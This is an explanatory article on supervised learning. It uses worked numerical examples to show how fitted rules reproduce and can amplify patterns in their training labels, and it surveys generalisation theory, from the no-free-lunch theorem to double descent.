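# Supervised learning and its training data: why learned rules reproduce the pattern of their examples, and what they do beyond them

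## Fitting a rule to labelled examples

Supervised learning is the most common form of machine learning. A computer program receives examples that pair an input with a recorded answer, fits a rule to them, and applies the rule to inputs whose answers are unknown. Spam filters work this way, as do programs that read handwritten postcodes, estimate a patient's prognosis from medical records, or translate English sentences into Danish. The word "supervised" refers to the recorded answers, which serve the same purpose as a teacher's corrections.

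Prediction from past cases is much older than computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley turned the birth and death records of Breslau into a table for pricing life annuities, without needing a theory of why people die when they do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with that table and dates the machine version of this method to 1957, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a device that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. Whenever the perceptron misclassified an image, it slightly corrected the coefficients of its formula. Current systems have far more coefficients, but they still learn by correcting them on examples.

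### Examples, labels and adjustable numbers

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) introduces the vocabulary through the case of a teacher who wants to predict from homework grades whether a student will pass the final exam. Last year's students are the training examples. For each student, the input is the average homework grade and the label is the recorded result, pass or fail. A label is the answer attached to a training example, and the rule learns to predict it.

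The simplest rule here is a threshold. The rule predicts that students above it will pass and students below it will fail, and training chooses where to put it. If the teacher has five homework grades for each student, the rule can have a weight for each assignment and a cutoff for the weighted sum, so that later assignments can count for more than earlier ones. These adjustable numbers are the rule's parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between units, and every setting of them gives a different rule. The learned rule, also called a "model" or "predictor", is the function from inputs to predictions that training produces.

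In classification the labels are categories, in regression they are numbers, and in translation each label is a whole sentence. Training treats every label as correct. If a clerk typed "fail" beside the name of a student who passed, the error counts as much in the calculation as a correct label.

### Scoring errors

Comparing one setting of the parameters with another requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the label. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one. For numerical labels, a common choice is the squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and label, which is greater for one large error than for several small ones that add up to the same amount.

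These losses are chosen for convenience, and a particular use may call for a different one. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a visit from the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire has a loss of 3,000,000, a false alarm 2,000, and a correct prediction zero. The cheapest policy is therefore to sound the alarm whenever the probability of fire exceeds roughly 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the cutoff drops to about 1 in 5,000. The best rule differs between the two houses, even if the sensor readings and fires are the same, because the owners stand to lose different amounts.

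### One step of gradient descent

Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small, and the usual method is gradient descent. For example, a courier might want to predict delivery times from distances with a one-parameter rule, "minutes = w × kilometres", and have three past deliveries to learn from. The search starts from an arbitrary value, here w = 1.

| Distance (km) | Label (minutes) | Prediction at w = 1 | Squared loss | Prediction at w = 1.5 | Squared loss |
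|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Average | | | 6 | | 2.17 |

At w = 1 every prediction is too low and the average loss is 6. The program now works out how the loss would change if w moved a little. For an example with input x and label y, the squared loss is (wx − y)², and its slope with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). The three slopes are −2, −4 and −24, which average −10. A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the parameter against the slope, by an amount that a chosen step size controls:

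new w = old w − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−10) = 1.5, and the average loss falls from 6 to 2.17. The slope there is about −5.3, so the next step takes w to about 1.77. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and w settles near 2.07 with an average loss of 0.64. No value of w brings the loss to zero, because no straight line through the origin passes through all three points. If the first step had used a step size of 0.3 instead, it would have moved w to 4 and tripled the loss to 18.

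A rule with a billion parameters has a billion slopes, and one update changes all the parameters together. Calculating the slopes over every example takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually estimate them at each step from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. This variant, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method in modern machine learning.

Gradient descent also restricts the choice of loss. Under the zero-one loss, a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every predicted category unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives no direction. Hardt and Recht point out that minimising the zero-one loss on a set of examples is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Practitioners therefore train with a smoother substitute, chosen mostly by trial and error, and count the mistakes afterwards.

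### True risk and empirical risk

The courier has no use for predictions about three deliveries that have already arrived. What matters is the error on future ones, and to define that error the theory needs a source from which the examples come. The training distribution is the probability distribution over inputs and labels from which the training examples are drawn. Write X and Y for an input and label drawn at random from it, and f for a rule. The true risk of f is its expected loss under that distribution:

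R(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Nobody can compute this number in practice, because nobody knows the distribution. The program has only its sample of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and on these it can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a family of rules, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik presented it as a general principle of induction, with older statistical methods such as least squares as special cases. In the courier's calculation, the family contained every rule of the form "w times distance", and gradient descent searched it for the one with the lowest average loss.

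The usual justification for the swap, which *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) repeats, is the law of large numbers: as the sample grows, the average loss converges to the expected loss. That argument is sound for a rule that somebody fixed before looking at the sample. Training does the reverse and picks the rule because it did well on the sample, so its empirical risk tends to flatter it. Hardt and Recht separate the two parts of the problem with an identity:

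R(f) = R̂(f) + [ R(f) − R̂(f) ]

The term in square brackets is the generalisation gap, the amount by which the true risk exceeds the empirical risk. A useful rule needs both a low empirical risk and a small gap. A rule that outputs 0 for every input has a gap close to zero, because it does about as badly on new cases as on old ones, but it is almost always useless.

### Holding examples out

An example in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) shows how wide the gap can be. A newcomer to a Pacific island samples some papayas at the market, then tries to predict from colour and softness whether others will taste good. One possible rule memorises the sample. It returns the recorded label for any papaya whose colour and softness exactly match one already tasted, and predicts "not tasty" for every other papaya. Its empirical risk is zero, so no rule can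 beat it on the training examples. Half of all papayas in the example are tasty, so the rule's true risk is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. Fitting the sample this closely while predicting new cases poorly is called overfitting.

The memorising rule is contrived, but the nearest-neighbour rule, an ordinary method, also gets a perfect training score. It gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. Each training example is most similar to itself, so the rule makes no training errors unless two identical inputs carry different labels. We therefore can't tell from the training score whether the rule is good.

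The remedy is to keep some examples out of training and compute the average loss on those. These examples had no influence on the choice of rule, so they test it as new cases would, and their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. Vapnik's paper reports a test of this kind on digits from the US Postal Service. A neural network trained on 9,709 digits misread 5.1% of 2,007 others, while the best method in the paper misread 3.3% and people misread about 2.5%. With a test set of that size, chance differences in which digits are included can shift a 5.1% error rate by about one percentage point in either direction.

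A test set stays informative only while nobody uses it to choose anything. Seldin compares the danger to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers turn up, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and get the place. Similarly, when a developer tries many rules on the held-out examples and keeps the best one, its score is partly luck. The standard precaution is to split the data into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for choosing among the fitted rules, and a test set for one final measurement. If the developer dislikes the result, tries another method and keeps it because it scores better on the same test set, the test set has become a second validation set.

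### What a good test score certifies

All of this assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Textbooks shorten this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call it a substantial assumption of the "uniformity of nature", the philosophers' phrase for the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

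Training examples are not always independent. If some of ten scans of one patient are in the training set and others are in the test set, a good score may reflect recognition of the patient more than of the disease. The distribution can also change between training and use, which is called distribution shift. Sometimes using the rule causes the change. Seldin describes a program that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predictions stop being true. It is often hard even to define a single distribution, which Hardt and Recht illustrate by asking readers to imagine drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences.

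A good test score shows good performance only on cases from the same source as the test examples. Engineers of automated vehicles state this limit by naming an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which they have evaluated the system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers of every deployed AI system need to state such a domain, because a test score is incomplete without one.

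Researchers compare their models on public test sets called benchmarks. According to Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a model's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another, even a similar one. Rankings carry over much better. Image classifiers that did well on ImageNet, the leading image benchmark of the 2010s, tended to do well on other datasets too, and in the same order. Hardt warns that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models.

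### Other ways to obtain a rule

Supervised learning differs from three other approaches. With hand-written rules, a programmer specifies the conditions and the answers. This works only for tasks that people can describe precisely enough, and few can say how they recognise a face. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled inputs, such as groups of similar customers or a transaction unlike the rest. In reinforcement learning, as *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) describes it, a system typically learns how to behave through trial and error, without a fixed set of labelled data.

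Supervised learning fits a rule to labelled examples instead of having a programmer write its conditions, so nobody needs to have written down, or even to know, the relationship that training finds. This raises three questions: what the rule takes from its examples, why it should be right about cases that were not among them, and what it does where examples are missing or misleading.

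## What the best-fitting rule reproduces

A rule fitted to labelled examples learns the typical label for each kind of input. Depending on the loss, "typical" means the average label, the probability of a label, or the most common label. A short calculation shows why. For the same reason, a rule can both predict labels well and repeat whatever practice produced them.

### The best prediction for each input

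The calculation assumes an ideal case in which the examples are unlimited, so the average loss on them equals the true risk, and the rule can give every input its own prediction. Hardt and Recht prove that the search for the best rule then splits into a separate problem for each input. The true risk is an average over inputs, and changing the prediction for one input does not affect the loss on the others, so the best rule minimises the expected loss at each input.

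Examples with the same input can have different labels. For example, two applicants with identical files may get different answers from the same employer. Suppose the labels are 0 or 1, and let p be the share of 1s among the examples with a given input. The rule must give all of these examples the same prediction, c.

| Loss | Expected loss at this input | Best prediction | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
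| Squared | p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² | p | 0.6 |
| Log | −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c) | p | 0.6 |
| Zero-one | 1 − p for predicting 1, p for predicting 0 | the more common label | 1 |

The result for squared loss holds for any numerical label. If m is the average label at the input, then

expected squared loss = variance of the labels + (m − c)²

*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) proves this by adding and subtracting m inside the square, after which the cross term averages to zero. This leaves the variance, which no prediction can reduce, and a term that is zero only when c equals m. When the labels are 0 and 1, their average is p.

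Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the usual loss for training classifiers. It is −log c when the label is 1 and −log(1 − c) when the label is 0, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The slope of its expected value is (1 − p)/(1 − c) − p/c, which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the minimum is at c = p. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states the results for squared and log loss in a single lemma, since both lead to the same quantity when labels are 0 or 1.

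Under zero-one loss, the best prediction is the most common label, whether 51% or 99% of the examples have it. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives an example in which the label is x with probability 0.8 and −x with probability 0.2. The best prediction is x under zero-one loss but 0.6x under squared loss, even though no example has the label 0.6x.

According to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), the best predictors for the standard losses can all be derived from the distribution of labels given inputs. Statisticians call the rule with the lowest true risk "Bayes optimal", but it is optimal only at predicting labels drawn from the training distribution. The calculation does not depend on how the labels were produced. The target of training is the average reading if the labels are thermometer readings, and how often managers made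 each decision if the labels are managers' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right.

### A hiring record with a 20-point gap

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, all with the same qualifications. It invited 600 of the A applicants and 400 of the B applicants to interview. The label is 1 for an invitation, and the inputs are the applicant's group and qualifications, of which only the group varies. Training with squared or log loss gives every A applicant a score of 0.6 and every B applicant 0.4.

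As forecasts of what the firm's managers would do, these scores are exactly right. As measures of qualification they are wrong, because the two groups are equally qualified. Training can't correct this, because the loss compares predictions only with the recorded decisions. The fitted scores have an average squared loss of 0.24, and a score of 0.5 for everyone would raise it to 0.25. By the only standard that training applies, equal scores are a mistake. (Removing the group column would equalise the scores only if no other column carried the same information.)

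The firm still has to turn scores into invitations. If it invites everyone with a score above 0.5, it invites all of A and none of B, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100. Training with zero-one loss gives the same result directly. With a cut-off below 0.4 the firm would invite everyone, and with one above 0.6 it would invite nobody, so either would remove the gap. If the firm instead ranks applicants by score and fills 1,000 interview places from the top of the list, all the places still go to A.

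A rule must exaggerate the gap in this way to match as many individual past decisions as possible. The cut-off at 0.5 agrees with the record for 60% of applicants. A lottery that invited each A applicant with probability 0.6 and each B applicant with probability 0.4 would preserve the 20-point gap, but it would agree with the record only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Choosing a cut-off is a separate step from fitting the scores. *Omnipredictors* (2021) notes that, under any loss, the best action for an input depends only on the average label for that input. A user with the correct scores could therefore change how heavily each kind of error counts, and adjust the cut-off to match, without going back to the data, as with the fire alarm in the two houses.

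Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so their scores spread out and the jump is smaller. If A's scores were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 and B's between 0.2 and 0.6, the averages would still be 0.6 and 0.4, but 75% of A and 25% of B would score above the 0.5 cut-off and be invited. If the inputs determined every past decision, all scores would be 0 or 1 and the gap would stay at 20 points. The cut-off adds most to the gap when the inputs predict the label poorly. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the inputs separate the labels poorly, even a Bayes-optimal classifier can nearly always predict a label that is only slightly more common in the data.

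### Frequent cases outweigh rare ones

So far the rule could give each group its own score. A rule with few parameters may have to make one number serve several kinds of case. Suppose that 90% of cases belong to a group in which the share of 1s is 0.8, and 10% to a group in which it is 0.3. The best single number under squared loss is the overall average:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

This prediction is off by 0.05 for the large group and by 0.45 for the small one. The small group's error is nine times as large because the large group has nine times as many cases. Predicting 0.55 would make the error 0.25 for both groups, but it would raise the avoidable part of the average loss from 0.0225 to 0.0625, so training won't produce that prediction unless someone gives the rare cases extra weight. If the small group made up only 1% of cases, it would have almost no effect on the fitted number,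 which would be 0.795.

In this example, limited flexibility erases a real difference between the groups, but it can also widen one. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines automated scoring of work by pupils who are still learning English, a small group in the training data. The gap in scores grows beyond the gap in the labels when the model gives too many high scores to the other pupils and too many low scores to the English learners. The paper predicts this pattern when training minimises the average loss and one group is small.

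A flexible rule can eventually fit both groups, but gradient descent usually fits the larger one first, because a group with few examples barely affects the average slope. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove in *When majority rules, minority loses* that under strong imbalance, the rule that fits everyone lies very close to a "stereotypical" rule that fits only the majority. Training can get near the stereotypical rule early and then take a long time to cover the small remaining distance to the rule that fits everyone, because the slopes there are tiny.

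The delay was measured as the extra training a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on the rare group after reaching 90% overall. On US census data, where the rare group was high-income women (3% of the training set), the network needed 416% more training. On satellite images, where the rare group was bluish pictures (also about 3%), it needed 45% more. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine the delay. In a third test, one of ten image classes was cut to 1% of its normal size, and accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. Larger networks generally needed less extra training, but they still needed some.

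### Bias amplification in image labelling

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured how an image-labelling system produced wider gender gaps than its training data contained. The study used about 60,000 web images of 212 activities that people perform, each labelled with the activity and who or what takes part in it. For each activity, the researchers calculated men's share of the people performing it in the training labels, then the same share in the model's predictions on unseen images.

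Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the images the model labelled as cooking. The gap between women and men therefore grew from about 33 percentage points to 68. The model scored combinations of labels together, so "cooking" could count as evidence for "woman" when the person in the picture was hard to make out. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's predictions differ more between groups than the labels it learned from.

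Cooking was an unusually strong case. Across activities that leaned towards one gender, the share of the favoured gender rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In a second dataset, which paired objects such as forks and keyboards with the gender of people in the picture, the average rise was 3.6 points. In both datasets, heavily skewed activities and objects showed more amplification. When the team adjusted the predictions to bring the shares closer to those in the training data, amplification in the activity task fell by about 40% on the test images, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%.

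The measure uses the training data as its baseline. As the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women has no bias amplification if the training labels have the same difference. The 60/40 hiring lottery would therefore have no bias amplification.

To find out when amplification occurs, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built image tasks in which they controlled the bias. They divided pictures into two classes and inverted some of them, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted and normal pictures formed two groups. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, but the team could choose how common it was in each class.

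The networks consistently amplified the correlation between group and class when it was intermediate. When there was no correlation, there was nothing to amplify. Very small and very large networks amplified it more than those in between. The effect was strongest early in training, when the networks relied on inversion because it was easier to detect than the picture's content. When the networks instead had to predict inversion, and the content defined the group, early training reduced the bias.

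Another experiment blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture clearly dominated. This suggests that amplification depends heavily on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class. The evidence comes from two-class image tasks with artificial groups, so it may not carry over to hiring or medicine.

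Image generators can also exaggerate a skew in their training data, even though they don't use a cut-off to choose between two labels. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a shallow generator trained on 90% handwritten sixes and 10% nines produced them in roughly those proportions, while deeper versions produced too many sixes. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models also typically exaggerate the biases in their training data.

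### When training falls short of the ideal

Nobody has unlimited data, and *Omnipredictors* notes that learning the exact average label for every input from a sample is impossible in general. Practitioners also deliberately keep rules from fitting the sample as closely as they could. Regularisation adds a penalty, typically on large parameter values, and early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. One could object that a real rule never reaches the ideal, so it need not reproduce the gap in the hiring record.

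Experiments with networks that fit their training labels perfectly weaken this objection. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort photographs into animals and objects after changing the label of 30% of the cats to "object". A Bayes-optimal rule would classify every cat as an animal, since 70% of them still had that label. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects but rarely did so with other animals, although no training label identified the cats. If applicants' files differ enough for a network to fit every past decision, it would follow the same pattern and invite about 60% of A and 40% of B.

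Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this result for the nearest-neighbour rule, and for other methods it is a conjecture with experimental support. It did not hold for a simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs, whose errors were not confined to cats. Regularisation and early stopping moved predictions towards the majority label. In the hiring record, that would be a move from 60% and 40% towards 100% and 0%, so these techniques can widen the gap.

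*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses a form of linear regression and compares one model trained on two groups with a separate model for each. The difference in error between the groups could be larger with the shared model, even when the groups were the same size. In some settings, the right amount of regularisation or training time avoided this.

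Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove more generally that any rule with nearly minimal loss, however it was obtained, must be close to calibrated within each group. A rule is calibrated within a group if, for example, 60% of the members it scores 0.6 have the label 1. For squared loss, the average calibration error is at most four times the square root of the excess loss, which is the rule's true risk minus that of the best rule with access to group membership. They also prove that a rule with small excess loss must preserve differences between groups in how common the label 1 is.

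In the hiring record, if a rule's average squared loss is 0.0001 above the minimum of 0.24, the two groups' average scores must still differ by at least 0.18, or 18 of the original 20 points. At 0.01 above the minimum, the gap can disappear. Regularisation strong enough to raise the loss that much could therefore remove the gap, but nothing in ordinary training is designed to do so.

Liu and colleagues also tested real rules, including one that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its scores were close to calibrated by gender and by race. More training examples brought the scores closer to calibration, but people with the same actual income label still got different average scores depending on their group.

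The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because their errors contribute little to the average loss. With an excess loss of 0.0001, the theorem limits the average calibration error to about 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 0.2, so the group's average score could be 0.6 when its true rate is 0.4.

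## Why a rule fitted to examples can be right about new cases

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules can disagree about every case outside it, so every learning method needs some other basis for choosing among them. For small or inflexible families of rules, a theory from the 1970s shows why the chosen rule will usually do about as well on new cases as on the examples. Large neural networks fall outside that theory but still do well on new cases, and researchers disagree about why.

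### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a courier records three yes-or-no facts about each parcel: whether it is going abroad, whether it is heavy, and whether the sender posted it on a Friday. There are eight kinds of parcel, and a rule labels each kind "late" or "on time", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

The courier has records of five of the eight kinds of parcel. All four domestic kinds arrived on time, and the fifth, a light parcel sent abroad on a Monday, arrived late. Eight of the 256 rules match these records, one for each way of labelling the three missing kinds.

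| Rule | Abroad, heavy | Abroad, Friday | Abroad, heavy, Friday | Correct if the courier predicts "late" for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | late | late | 3 |
| 2 | late | late | on time | 2 |
| 3 | late | on time | late | 2 |
| 4 | on time | late | late | 2 |
| 5 | late | on time | on time | 1 |
| 6 | on time | late | on time | 1 |
| 7 | on time | on time | late | 1 |
| 8 | on time | on time | on time | 0 |

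Predicting "late" three times gives an average of 1.5 correct answers across the eight rules. Any other set of predictions has the same average, because each prediction is right under exactly four of the eight rules.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general result. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the labels of m inputs are known. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules match the known labels, and for any other input and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules assign that label to that input. The proof is by counting, since fixing the label of one unseen input leaves the labels of n − m − 1 inputs free. In the courier's case, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5.

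*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a version of this result for randomly drawn examples. For any two-label learning method, and any training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of examples on which some rule makes no errors. Yet when trained on examples from that distribution, the method has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a rule that mislabels a new example with probability at least 1/8.

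The theorem shows that no method can do better than guessing on unseen inputs for every possible true labelling. Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove this limit. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a series of problems as one larger problem, in which each "label" is the complete solution of a smaller one, so the same counting argument applies.

The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good in practice. The average of 1.5 gives all eight rules the same weight, but a courier who knows about customs checks would weight some rules more heavily than others. The theorem also leaves room for some general guarantees. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, distinguishes an absolute justification, which no method can have, from one relative to a family of rules. A method can reliably find nearly the best rule in a given family, even though nothing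 ensures that the family contains a good one.

### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. The term does not imply prejudice. Three common methods have quite different biases, as the courier's records show.

In a linear rule, each fact shifts the weighted score by the same amount whatever the other facts are. A linear rule can produce any of the eight rules in the table except rule 7. A light parcel sent abroad on a Monday is late. If making it heavy lowers the score enough to change the answer to "on time", and posting it on a Friday instead does too, then doing both must lower the score further, and the answer is still "on time".

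A decision tree applies a sequence of tests, each on one input, and the usual training methods tend to produce trees with few tests. Here a single test, whether the parcel is going abroad, separates the late parcel from the others. The resulting tree is therefore rule 1, which predicts "late" for all three missing kinds.

The nearest-neighbour rule assumes that similar inputs have the same label. If similarity means the number of matching answers, the closest record to a heavy parcel sent abroad on a Friday is the heavy domestic parcel posted on a Friday, which differs in one answer. The light foreign parcel differs in two. The rule therefore predicts "on time", the opposite of the tree's prediction, though both methods fit all five records. If the courier counted a difference in destination as three differences, the prediction would change to "late". The bias of this method is therefore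 largely in how it measures distance.

### A guarantee for a finite family of rules

The classical theory asks how many examples are enough for the empirical risk to be close to the true risk. For one rule that somebody fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. With zero-one loss and n independent examples,

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Training, however, chooses the rule after looking at the sample. The way around this is to require the two risks to be close for every rule in the family at once, so that they are also close for whichever rule training picks. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. For a family of N rules, this gives

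P( some rule is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²)

To keep that probability below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For a family of 2²⁰ rules (about a million), a tolerance ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is about 17.55, and dividing it by 0.005 gives about 3,500 examples. A single rule fixed in advance would need about 740, so choosing among a million rules takes less than five times as many examples. Doubling the family adds only about 140 examples, but halving the tolerance to 0.025 quadruples the number to about 14,000.

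On such a sample, empirical risk minimisation also picks a rule whose true risk is close to the lowest in the family. The chosen rule's true risk is at most 0.05 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most 0.05 above the best rule's true risk. The chosen rule's true risk is therefore within 0.10 of the best rule's.

The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it weakens as the family of rules grows. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible inputs and 2 to the power of a million possible rules. If the family contains all of these rules, the formula requires about 145 million examples, far more than the number of possible inputs.

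The formula depends on how many rules the family has, not on which rules they are. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The examples are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11. Most people would guess the function x, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and its value at 0 is 9 instead of 0. The first function belongs to the family of 361 straight lines, and the second to a family of 361 cubics. The guarantee is the same for both families, so it gives no reason to start with the lines.

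### Capacity

Counting the rules in a family doesn't work for linear rules, because their weights can take infinitely many values. Theorists instead use capacity, a measure of how flexibly a family can fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, the standard measure is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their capacity is 3.

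For two-label problems, a guarantee that holds for every distribution exists exactly when the capacity is finite, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Capacity often increases with the number of parameters, but not always. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite capacity. They also stress that capacity is a property of the family, not of the individual rules in it. A small family made up entirely of complicated rules would have the same guarantee as an equally small family of simple ones.

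Low capacity keeps the generalisation gap small, but a family can be too restricted to contain any good rule. Textbooks therefore advised using a family of intermediate size, or a large one with a penalty on complexity. As the family grows, the error on new cases should first fall, then rise as training begins to fit noise.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this account fits neural networks badly. They trained the same networks twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. One run used the true labels, and the other used a random label for every training image. The figures below are for training without regularisation such as weight penalties.

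| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer network | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

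Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so test accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. The networks still fitted the training labels, with unchanged training settings and only a modest increase in training time. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

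A guarantee based on capacity covers every rule in the family, including those that fit random labels and fail on new images, so it is essentially empty for these networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the part of the family ordinary training can reach isn't small either, because the same procedure reached the rules that fit random labels. Limiting the guarantee to that part therefore doesn't solve the problem.

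Explicit regularisation doesn't fully explain why a fitted rule works on new cases. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception's test accuracy was already about 86% without a weight penalty or randomly cropped training images, and that using both raised it to 89.05%.

### Benign interpolation and double descent

A rule interpolates if it fits every training example exactly. When it also predicts new cases well, researchers call this benign interpolation, or benign overfitting. It is most surprising when labels are noisy. If noise means that even the best possible rule has a true risk of 10%, a rule with no training errors must have a generalisation gap of at least 10 percentage points. More data cannot reduce the gap below that, so no theorem guaranteeing that the gap shrinks to zero can apply.

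Studies of linear models suggest how a rule can fit noise without much harm. The fitted function can be the sum of a smooth part, which makes the predictions, and narrow spikes, which fit the noisy labels. New cases rarely land on a spike, so the spikes rarely affect predictions. But fitting noise can do more harm. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, the network that fitted wrong labels on 30% of the training cats made the same mistake on roughly 30% of new cats.

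In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) describe double descent, a pattern that can appear as a family of models grows past the point of perfect fit. In one experiment they trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of features. Each feature was a fixed random function of the image, and the prediction was a weighted sum of the features. With more features, error on new digits first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every example, where the model's predictions were useless. With still more features, error fell again, ending below its earlier minimum.

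At the peak, typically only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it can include enormous weights that make the predictions swing wildly between examples. With more features, many settings fit, and the experimenters always chose the one with the smallest weights. In a simpler demonstration with ten data points, they fitted one curve with 40 features and another with 4,000. The size of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother. Having more features helped because it allowed a smoother rule that still fitted the data.

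The peak is famous, but *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that error usually falls steadily as a network grows, and that a peak can appear when the training labels contain noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite work arguing that the second descent disappears for several older methods, though not for deep networks, when one counts the effective number of parameters.

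Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks, since simple linear models reproduce both benign interpolation and double descent. On this view, good generalisation needs a flexible family of rules and a "soft" inductive bias, which favours simple rules without excluding complicated ones. This leaves open where a neural network's bias comes from and why it should suit real data.

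### Bias from the training procedure

When several rules fit the examples equally well, gradient descent can favour one of them without anyone having programmed it to. Suppose the courier predicts delivery time as w₁ × kilometres + w₂ × stops, and has one record: 1 kilometre, 2 stops, 5 minutes. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it exactly. The record has twice as many stops as kilometres, so at every step the slope of the error for w₂ is twice the slope for w₁. If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio 1 to 2 and stop at (1, 2). The sum of their squares is 5, the smallest of any pair that fits, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

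But the result depends on the starting point. From (4, 0), gradient descent stops at (4.2, 0.4), which fits the record just as well but gives different predictions for other deliveries.

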